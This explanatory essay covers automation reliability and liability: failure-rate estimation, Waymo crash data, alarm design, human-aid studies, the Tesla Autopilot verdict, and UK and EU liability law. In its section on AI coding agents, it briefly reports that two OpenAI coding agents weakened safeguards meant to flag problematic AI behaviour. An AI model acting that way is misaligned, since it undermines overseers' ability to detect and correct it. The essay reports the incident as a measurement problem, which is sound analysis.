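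The choice between the level 4 and level 6 conflict tools depends heavily on the failure rate. Level 6 had the lower routine cost, but if each tool fails once in 10,000 hours, level 4 was cheaper overall once the average loss from an unrecovered failure exceeded $5 million. The break-even loss is $500,000 at one failure in 1,000 hours and $50 million at one in 100,000 hours. A designer who doesn't know which of these rates applies can't determine which tool is cheaper overall when the average loss is between $500,000 and $50 million.

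### What an average failure rate hides

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned in 2000 that a mean failure rate doesn't show how much the rate varies. A tool that fails once in 10,000 hours on average may rarely fail in calm weather but often in storms, when controllers are busiest. The figures below are invented, but they average to the failure and recovery rates of the level 4 tool.

| Weather | Share of hours | Tool fails | Controller recovers | Unrecovered failures per million hours of operation |
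|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | Once in 100,000 hours | 92% | About 1 |
| Storm | 5% | Once in 550 hours | 52% | About 43 |
| Average | | Once in 10,000 hours | 90% | |

Multiplying the tool's average failure rate by the average share of failures that controllers don't recover from gives 10 unrecovered failures per million hours. The true number is about 44, because the tool fails most when controllers are least able to recover. A designer therefore needs to estimate both rates separately for each kind of weather before multiplying them.

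Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that some failures arise because the designer's assumptions do not hold in a particular situation, even though every component works. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a part wears out, but they have no such records for an assumption they didn't notice they were making.

Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, well within the target of one in a billion. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a mistake in software they share, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the target allows. The result depends almost entirely on the share of failures with a common cause, which engineers have no reason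 to measure if they believe the channels are independent.

### How much failure-free experience is enough

A system that has never failed may still have a failure rate well above zero. To see how far above, find the rate $p$ at which $N$ trials without a failure would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a system runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the hours it has run. Showing that the conflict tool fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure. One sector working around the clock would need almost three and a half years. A national system with a million sector-hours a year would need 11 days, but only if it installed the unproven tool everywhere. To check a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000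 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would have to fly for a thousand years. Manufacturers have to calculate such rates from the failure rates of the parts and accept the risk that the parts fail together.

Driving is between these extremes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Even a fleet with half the human rate would probably fail this test, because it would get that far without a fatal crash only about 22 percent of the time. If the fleet has one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 475 million miles.

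Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, according to *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

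That is plenty of data on injury crashes. Chance alone might move a count of 185 up or down by about 27, so if the human figure is right, the reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent. There is much less data on fatal crashes. At the human rate, the same distance would produce only about 2.7 of them, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about one time in 15. Even with no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. The large fall in serious-injury crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, since much of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

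Researchers outside the company have also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes their study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's own figures work out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.8 for human drivers, an 82 percent reduction. The two analyses probably count different crashes, so both percentages could be right.

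A long record is less useful if the system has changed over that time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. If only the latest 50 million miles reflected the current software, and none involved a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The record also depends on remote staff, who help when a car runs into problems. If Waymo gave each of them more cars, past crash rates might no longer be a good guide to future ones.

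An average over all roads also does not reveal a weakness on a few of them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Corrective actions after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its injury figures. The cars may have had no broken parts. They met road conditions their software could not handle, which is the kind of failure the 2000 paper warned about.

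### Alarms and the people who hear them

A warning system's reliability depends even more on people, because an alarm prevents harm only if somebody responds to it. Suppose a hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of hazards but gives false alarms on 5 percent of safe occasions. The first row below shows the results over 100,000 occasions, and the other rows change one figure at a time.

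| Hazards | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Perfect detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are true, while a much lower false-alarm rate would raise it to about half. The last row shows why reliability is hard to estimate in advance. A manufacturer can measure the detection and false-alarm rates precisely in a laboratory and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how likely an alarm is to be true, because nobody knows exactly how common the hazard is.

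In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested how student pilots react to false alerts. The pilots simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a cursor on target, while a second display warned them about aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments, but it produced as many misses as false alerts in one and four false alerts for every miss in the other.

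When false alerts were more common, the pilots complied with alerts less, but they tracked the target better and judged conflicts more accurately. This is probably because pilots can ignore the traffic display while no alert is sounding if the alerting system seldom misses anything. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alerts to avoid misses.

Applying this conclusion to rare hazards would be risky. More than half the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so even the version with more false alerts was right 72 percent of the time when it sounded. A controller whose alarms are right 2 percent of the time has far more reason to ignore them. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that a high false-alarm rate can lead people to ignore an aid, and that well over half the alarms in some air traffic systems may be false. Extra false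 alarms presumably start to do more harm than good somewhere between 72 percent and 2 percent, but these experiments don't show where.

This is why the best alarm setting for the machine alone may be wrong for the machine and the person together, as *Systems with Human Monitors* found. Suppose the designer sets the detector in the first row of the table to sound only on stronger evidence. It then catches only 76 of the 100 hazards, but it gives about 500 false alarms instead of 4,995. If the machine worked alone, the original setting would be better whenever a miss did more harm than about 237 false alarms, which is surely true of a collision.

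A controller might respond to 60 percent of alarms at the original setting and 95 percent at the stricter one, where about 13 percent of alarms are true. Leaving aside hazards the controller would notice without an alarm, the controller and alarm together would catch 57 hazards at the original setting and 72 at the stricter one. The stricter setting would then give fewer misses as well as fewer false alarms. The original setting could be better only if the controller responded to more than 76 percent of its alarms. These response rates are invented, but a designer who leaves out response rates is in effect assuming 100 percent. *Systems with Human Monitors* adds that designers can make large gains by choosing the setting to suit the operator's workload.

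Some aids are so inaccurate that people would do better without them. Wickens and Colcombe put the dividing line at a reliability of about 75 percent, citing research by Wickens and Dixon and by Maltz and Shinar. People may keep depending on an aid that falls below that line, so a designer can't count on them to abandon it.

The 75 percent figure is misleading for rare hazards, however. If a hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000, a device that never sounds is right 99.9 percent of the time. A better measure is sensitivity, written $d'$, which does not depend on how common the hazard is:

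$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. In these terms, the dividing line is about 1.35. The detector in the first row of the table scores about 3.3, so it is far more accurate than the minimum, and 98 percent of its alarms are still false.

A more reliable machine does not always make a person and machine perform better together. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students looked for weapons in X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. When the aid reported only "Danger" or "Safe", the students' sensitivity was about 70 percent higher than the aid's alone with the least reliable aid, but only 11 percent higher with the most reliable one. When the most reliable aid also gave two less certain messages, the students' sensitivity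 was 1.87, against 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time.

Each level of reliability had only six students, so the exact figures are uncertain. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the aid, which makes people look better compared with the aid. But the result is a reason not to assume that a human check can only add to a machine's accuracy.

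### Recommendations depend on values

Reliability becomes harder even to define when a machine moves from describing a situation to recommending what to do. A diagnosis eventually turns out to be right or wrong. Whether to operate also depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated illness. If $P$ is the probability that the patient is ill, $U$ the cost of unnecessary treatment and $N$ the cost of leaving the illness untreated, treatment is the better choice when

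$$P\,N > (1-P)\,U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{U}{U+N}.$$

Suppose the designers of a medical assistant consider an untreated illness nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The assistant will recommend surgery whenever the probability of illness is above 10 percent. A doctor who considers it only three times as bad will want to operate above 25 percent. If a patient has a 20 percent chance of being ill, the two will disagree about surgery even though they agree on that probability. The patient, who has to live with the result, may weigh the two errors differently from both of them.

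A hospital that counted every rejected recommendation as an error would underestimate the assistant's accuracy. It could instead check the assistant's probabilities separately. Of the patients given a 20 percent chance of illness, about one in five should turn out to be ill. This test is factual, but passing it doesn't show that the recommendations are good.

The conflict tool has the same problem. Air traffic controllers can check whether two aircraft were going to come too close. But the tool's recommendation to turn one aircraft rather than have the other climb depends partly on how it weighs one airline's delay against the other's fuel, so a controller who rejects it has not necessarily found a fault.

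### One AI agent, several success rates

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, show why a single reliability figure for a whole system is of little use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25 percent of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

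A company deciding how far to automate "research" as a whole would have to average these figures and would probably choose the wrong level of automation for both jobs. The 2000 model avoids this by setting a separate level for each function. An agent might monitor training runs alone and alert a researcher when something looks wrong, while an engineer approves every piece of code before anyone uses it.

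A 25 percent success rate can still make an agent worth using. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, and the person has to do it anyway if the agent fails. With success rate $s$, the agent saves time on average if

$$\text{time to check its work} < s \times 180 \text{ minutes}.$$

The limit on checking time is 45 minutes for the code and about 142 minutes for the monitoring, so an engineer who can test the code in ten minutes should let the agent try. The calculation assumes that checking reveals every failure. If the checker misses a tenth of them, about 7 or 8 in every 100 coding jobs will go into use with a fault, compared with about 2 in 100 monitoring jobs. How much this matters depends on the loss a fault causes, which the success rate doesn't measure.

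These rates also change quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. A level of automation that suited the March figures might be too cautious by October. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers had learned to hand over only tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved, and it would overstate how well the agents would do on the remaining work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

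A success rate can also leave out the most serious failures. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. An agent that did this could still complete its task and be included as a success in a simple count of completed tasks. To calculate a failure rate from the two known incidents, somebody would also have to count the jobs in which an agent could have done the same but did not.

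### Reliability that declines unnoticed

An estimate that was right when the system went into service can become wrong without anyone noticing. A camera lens may get dirty, for example, or a factory may change the product that an inspection system examines. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how far a system's reliability has to decline before people report it.

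The study's 60 participants each completed 12 rounds of looking for scratches on smartphone screens with the help of an aid. At first the aid was right 75 percent of the time in half the rounds and 90 percent in the others. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without warning. The participants checked each of its next 100 judgments and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

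| Over 100 judgments | Aid starts at 75% | Aid starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at which half of people report a failure | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Increase in errors that this represents | About 10% | About 46% |
| Chance of a report when nothing has changed | About 31% | About 9% |

The last two rows follow from the published figures. When the aid started at 90 percent, participants needed a much larger increase in errors before they reported a decline. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance. But with the worse aid, participants would have reported a nonexistent decline nearly a third of the time, so they were not simply more perceptive with it.

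Part of the difficulty is statistical and would remain however closely people paid attention. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false report, someone would need to check roughly 250 judgments. Detecting a fall from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, which doubles the number of errors, would take roughly 9,000. The participants also knew that a decline was possible and checked every judgment. Operators who check one judgment in fifty would take far longer to detect a decline, and complacency would add to the delay. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, so that users don't have to remember scattered errors, but somebody would still have to find out which judgments were wrong.

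### Which figures to collect first

An authority choosing between the two conflict tools does not need to know everything equally well. Level 6 saves 0.4 an hour in routine cost, so the tools cost the same when

$$q \times (r_4 - r_6) \times L = 0.4,$$

where $q$ is the failure rate, $r_4$ and $r_6$ are the controllers' recovery rates with each tool, and $L$ is the average loss when they don't recover. Suppose the authority knows the failure rate to within a factor of two and the difference in recovery to within a factor of three. It doesn't know whether one unrecovered failure in 100 ends in a collision or one in 1,000, which changes the loss by a factor of ten. It should then work on the loss first, even though failure rates are easier to measure.

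The authority could measure the failure rate by running the tool on live traffic without showing its advice to controllers. This would produce thousands of hours of data at no risk. Analysts should record the data separately for each kind of weather, traffic level and software version. Controllers will already have moved some aircraft apart, so analysts would have to reconstruct what would have happened to those aircraft without the controllers' action.

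That trial can't show how controllers respond to the tool. To find out, the authority could insert failures into simulator training or borrow a method from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. This method measures attention during ordinary work, but it also makes threats appear more common than they are, which probably keeps screeners more alert.

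Counting collisions would be a very slow way to measure the loss. A national system using the level 6 tool might have about 50 unrecovered failures a year. Showing that fewer than one in 100 ends in a collision would take 300 failures without a collision, or six years. The authority could learn sooner by recording how close the aircraft came in each failure and estimating the collision rate from those distances. The estimate would depend on assumptions about the closest encounters, which are the rarest. The level 4 tool would produce only about 10 such failures a year, so starting with it would be safer, but the authority would learn more slowly.

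## Should liability count, and whose liability?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed liability among their secondary criteria in 2000 but did not say whose liability a designer should consider. An authority choosing between the conflict tools would count the whole loss from a collision, while the company selling them would count only what it expects to pay.

"Liability" can mean a cost to the manufacturer, such as $300 million in damages after a collision. It can also mean a rule about who pays, such as a law that makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, or a judgment about who was responsible, such as an inquiry's finding that the controller should have noticed the conflict. The person judged responsible is often not the one who pays. For example, an employer may cover all the damages while the controller loses their career.

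### The same loss in two sets of accounts

Suppose a collision does $1 billion of harm and a court orders the supplier to pay $300 million of it. Society has still lost $1 billion, because the payment only moves money from the supplier to the victims. An authority that added the damages to the harm would count $300 million twice and get $1.3 billion. The only additional loss is the cost of the lawsuit, such as the lawyers' time. The supplier's own cost is just the $300 million and any lost business.

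This difference is the main argument for liability. Passengers do not choose the conflict tool, so a supplier that never had to pay for their injuries would have little financial reason to make failures easier to recover from. But liability can push a firm towards the wrong design if the share of the harm it must pay for depends on who was nominally in charge. The table uses invented figures for two versions of a car.

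| Over the life of one car | Driver supervises | Car drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from crashes | $1,000 | $400 |
| Manufacturer's share | 10% | 100% |
| Manufacturer pays | $100 | $400 |
| Driver's insurer pays | $900 | $0 |

The self-driving car does less than half the harm but costs its manufacturer four times as much in damages, so a manufacturer that considered only its own liability would keep the driver responsible.

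The market could correct this. Buyers who no longer had to insure against $900 of harm should be willing to pay more for the car, and an extra $300 would cover the manufacturer's added damages. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability for its cars in self-driving mode, though it was not yet selling cars with that mode. The market won't correct the problem if insurers don't lower their premiums, or if the supervised car's victims were bearing the $900 themselves.

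### Who could have prevented the harm

The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner owed a precaution if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident and $L$ the loss. Few precautions prevent every accident, so $P$ should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. If a $50 camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road prevents one $10 million crash per 100,000 cars, it saves $100 per car and the manufacturer should install it.

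Hand's formula is the British test of reasonable practicability with a disproportion factor of 1. To use it, a court needs the same failure rates and losses that are hard to estimate in advance. The court also sees only the case that went wrong, which can make the accident look more predictable than it was.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed avoiding much of this calculation by having a court or legislature place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to find the best precaution, and nobody else needs to know what it is.

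For automation, this often means holding the manufacturer liable. If a million drivers each had to spend an extra hour a year watching for a particular software fault, and their time was worth $20 an hour, their watching would cost $20 million a year. A $5 million software fix would be much cheaper and more dependable. But the driver may be the only one who can do anything once the car is heading for an obstacle.

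### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through an intersection at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

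The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records facts that support both sides. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on that road, and in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But in three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse and did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. It also let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the owner's manual warned against it.

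So the easiest way to prevent the crash depends on the period considered. In the last five seconds, McGee only had to look up. Over the previous three months, Tesla could probably have stopped drivers from clearing a strikeout by shifting gears, at very little cost per car. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the remedy in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. But it was also accepted that McGee could have dropped the phone and crashed without Autopilot.

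Judge Beth Bloom sent the main claims to trial. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Stempel, 2026).

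Economists have a justification for making a firm pay more than its share of the harm. If victims succeed in only one case out of five, a firm that pays the exact harm each time will bear only a fifth of the harm it does. The right payment is therefore

$$\text{total damages} = \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{chance that the firm has to pay}}.$$

Tesla's total of about $243 million is 5.7 times its compensatory damages, so it would be about right if Tesla had to pay in roughly one such case in six. Florida juries do not use this formula, since punitive damages there depend on how badly the defendant behaved. The formula would also be hard to apply, because Tesla has settled other cases confidentially. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that Tesla settled one in September 2026 about a fatal crash into a parked fire truck.

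The verdict is also unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver who was 67 percent responsible would have recovered no damages. Liability therefore gives a manufacturer less reason to protect inattentive drivers than to protect the people they hit.

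Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with three trade associations in July, supports Tesla. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard at the time: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. If adding one safety feature makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies may decide to add none.

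The Chamber also argued that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions. That risk belongs in $B$, but it applies to only one of the three features, since a camera that watches the driver doesn't make the car brake. The broader argument about innovation depends on the assumption that Autopilot only added safety. But the federal road safety regulator had concluded that Autopilot's controls on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. If so, Autopilot created part of the need for the missing features.

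Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The smaller request would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

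### The person who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The operator is the person nearest to the accident and has a clear duty to prevent it, but may have had little real control. Elish's examples include the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

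A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description fairly well. An Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the backup driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators criticised the driver but also found that Uber had done too little to counter the complacency that comes from supervising automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

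The driver neglected a job that involved watching the road, so some of the blame was fair. But if a company can expect the operator to take most of the blame, it has less incentive to find out whether anyone could do the operator's job. To distinguish a real supervisor from a nominal one, a designer would need to measure how much the person affects what happens.

### A person's share, in bits

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed such a measure. It uses entropy, which in information theory is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a machine that gives advice and a person who decides, the person's share of responsibility is

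$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

$Z$ is the final action and $Y$ is the machine's advice. $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the action before knowing the advice, and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the advice completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the advice.

Suppose the conflict tool recommends a turn in half of all cases and no turn in the other half, and that the controller overrules each kind of advice 5 percent of the time. Half of all cases still end in a turn, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

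$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

so the controller's share is 29 percent. Other rates of overruling give the following shares.

| Controller overrules the tool | Controller's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 1 time in 20 | 29% |
| 1 time in 5 | 72% |
| 1 time in 2 | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent information about the object. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, the person's share fell below 20 percent, even though the person could overrule every recommendation. When both were equally sensitive, the person's share was about 40 to 60 percent if that sensitivity was high and 60 to 80 percent if it was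 low. Keeping a human "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

The measure describes a controller's influence, not the quality of their judgment. In the table, a controller who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would get a share of 100 percent, while one who carefully checked every recommendation and found nothing wrong would get 0. Because the share is an average over many decisions, it can't show who caused a particular crash. It also isn't comparable with the jury's 67 percent, which was a judgment about how McGee should have behaved.

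The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer found that a person who must approve an action and a person who can only veto it may have the same share. For the conflict tool, this would make levels 5 and 6 equivalent, although they have opposite results when a busy controller does nothing. The model could still provide a useful warning. If a company plans to hold the operator responsible for a system but the operator's calculated share is 3 percent, somebody should question the operator's role.

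### How the law divides liability by level

Lawyers and regulators often classify automated cars using the six levels defined by the engineering body SAE, which differ from the ten-point scale. Level 2 is partial automation such as Autopilot, which the driver must supervise. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car can reach a safe stop without help.

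Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot have a car authorised as self-driving and still rely on the driver to watch for the car's mistakes.

| Type of car | Who answers for how the car drives | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
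| Driver assistance | The driver | Watch the road and stay in control |
| Self-driving, with a "user-in-charge" | The company that obtained the authorisation | Be fit to drive and take over when asked |
| Self-driving, with no user-in-charge | That company, and a licensed operator that oversees the journey | Nothing |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. Regulators therefore have to decide how long a distracted person needs to regain awareness of the road, and too short a period would make the user-in-charge a moral crumple zone. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which would be relevant to a name like Autopilot.

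A separate Act, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove that the software was defective. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, whatever the level of automation. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. Courts may presume that a product was defective if the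 manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. They must also consider safety requirements, which should eventually include the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

The directive treats a careless operator quite differently than Florida law does. If a defect and a third party's mistake both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some from the third party. Tesla's 33 percent share came to $42.6 million, which implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. Under the directive, a bystander could claim all of that from the manufacturer of a defective car, however careless the driver was. European courts would probably award much less in total, but the manufacturer would gain less from blaming the driver. But a court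 can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was careless.

### Alarms that protect the manufacturer

Liability can also affect how often an alarm sounds. In *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, by Brill, Bliss and colleagues, Bliss argues that designers who think in terms of a duty to warn often produce systems that warn too much. His example is the tyre-pressure light in cars, which may come on because of cold weather or a dead sensor battery. He doesn't measure how much of this is due to the law, but designers have a clear incentive to add warnings. Someone harmed by a hazard can sue because the system didn't warn them, whereas a false alarm briefly annoys a great many people, hardly any of whom sue.

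The earlier example of a sensitive and a stricter alarm setting shows how much harm this could do. The invented response rates give these results for 100 real hazards.

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 24 |
| Alarm sounds and the controller ignores it | 38 | 4 |
| Controller responds | 57 | 72 |

The stricter setting is safer overall. But suppose courts hold the manufacturer liable only when the alarm stays silent, and hold the controller liable for ignoring an alarm. The manufacturer would then be liable for 5 accidents at the sensitive setting and 24 at the stricter one, so it would choose the sensitive setting.

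A court could remove this incentive by holding manufacturers partly responsible for warnings that people predictably ignore. The Florida jury may have done something like this, since Tesla's car had warned McGee repeatedly before and during the final drive. But if manufacturers become liable whatever they do, they have no legal reason to prefer a good alarm to a bad one.

### How jurors judge people who use AI

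Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how ordinary people assign blame when a doctor and an AI system disagree. More than 1,300 participants read about radiologists being sued over a missed abnormality and decided, as jurors, whether the radiologist was liable. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient at these rates.

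| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the differences come from what participants knew about the AI. Bernstein suggests people tend to think of AI as almost infallible until they see its error rate.

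This could make a radiologist reluctant to overrule the AI even with good reason. Ordering another scan would be legally safer, but it would expose some healthy patients to extra tests. The radiologist would then be producing false alarms, much like an alarm that sounds too often.

Even with this penalty, AI may reduce the number of cases radiologists lose. Going by these figures, a radiologist who misses 100 bleeds without AI would lose about 56 cases if every patient sued. With AI, the radiologist would have to miss about 75 bleeds to lose as many, even if the AI had found all of them. So if AI prevents more than a quarter of misses, the radiologist should lose fewer cases. This assumes that patients are equally likely to sue with or without AI, which may be wrong, because a record of the AI's correct finding is excellent evidence for a lawyer.

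Hospitals can also change how radiologists use the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a further experiment with 282 participants. They were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than when the radiologist read it before and again after. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. An independent first reading may also catch more errors, but this experiment can't show that, because the radiologist missed the abnormality in both cases.

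Treatment decisions are less clear-cut, because the AI may recommend something unusual. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts have more influence than lay jurors. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

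| AI's advice | Doctor's response | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. For unusual advice, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were about equal.

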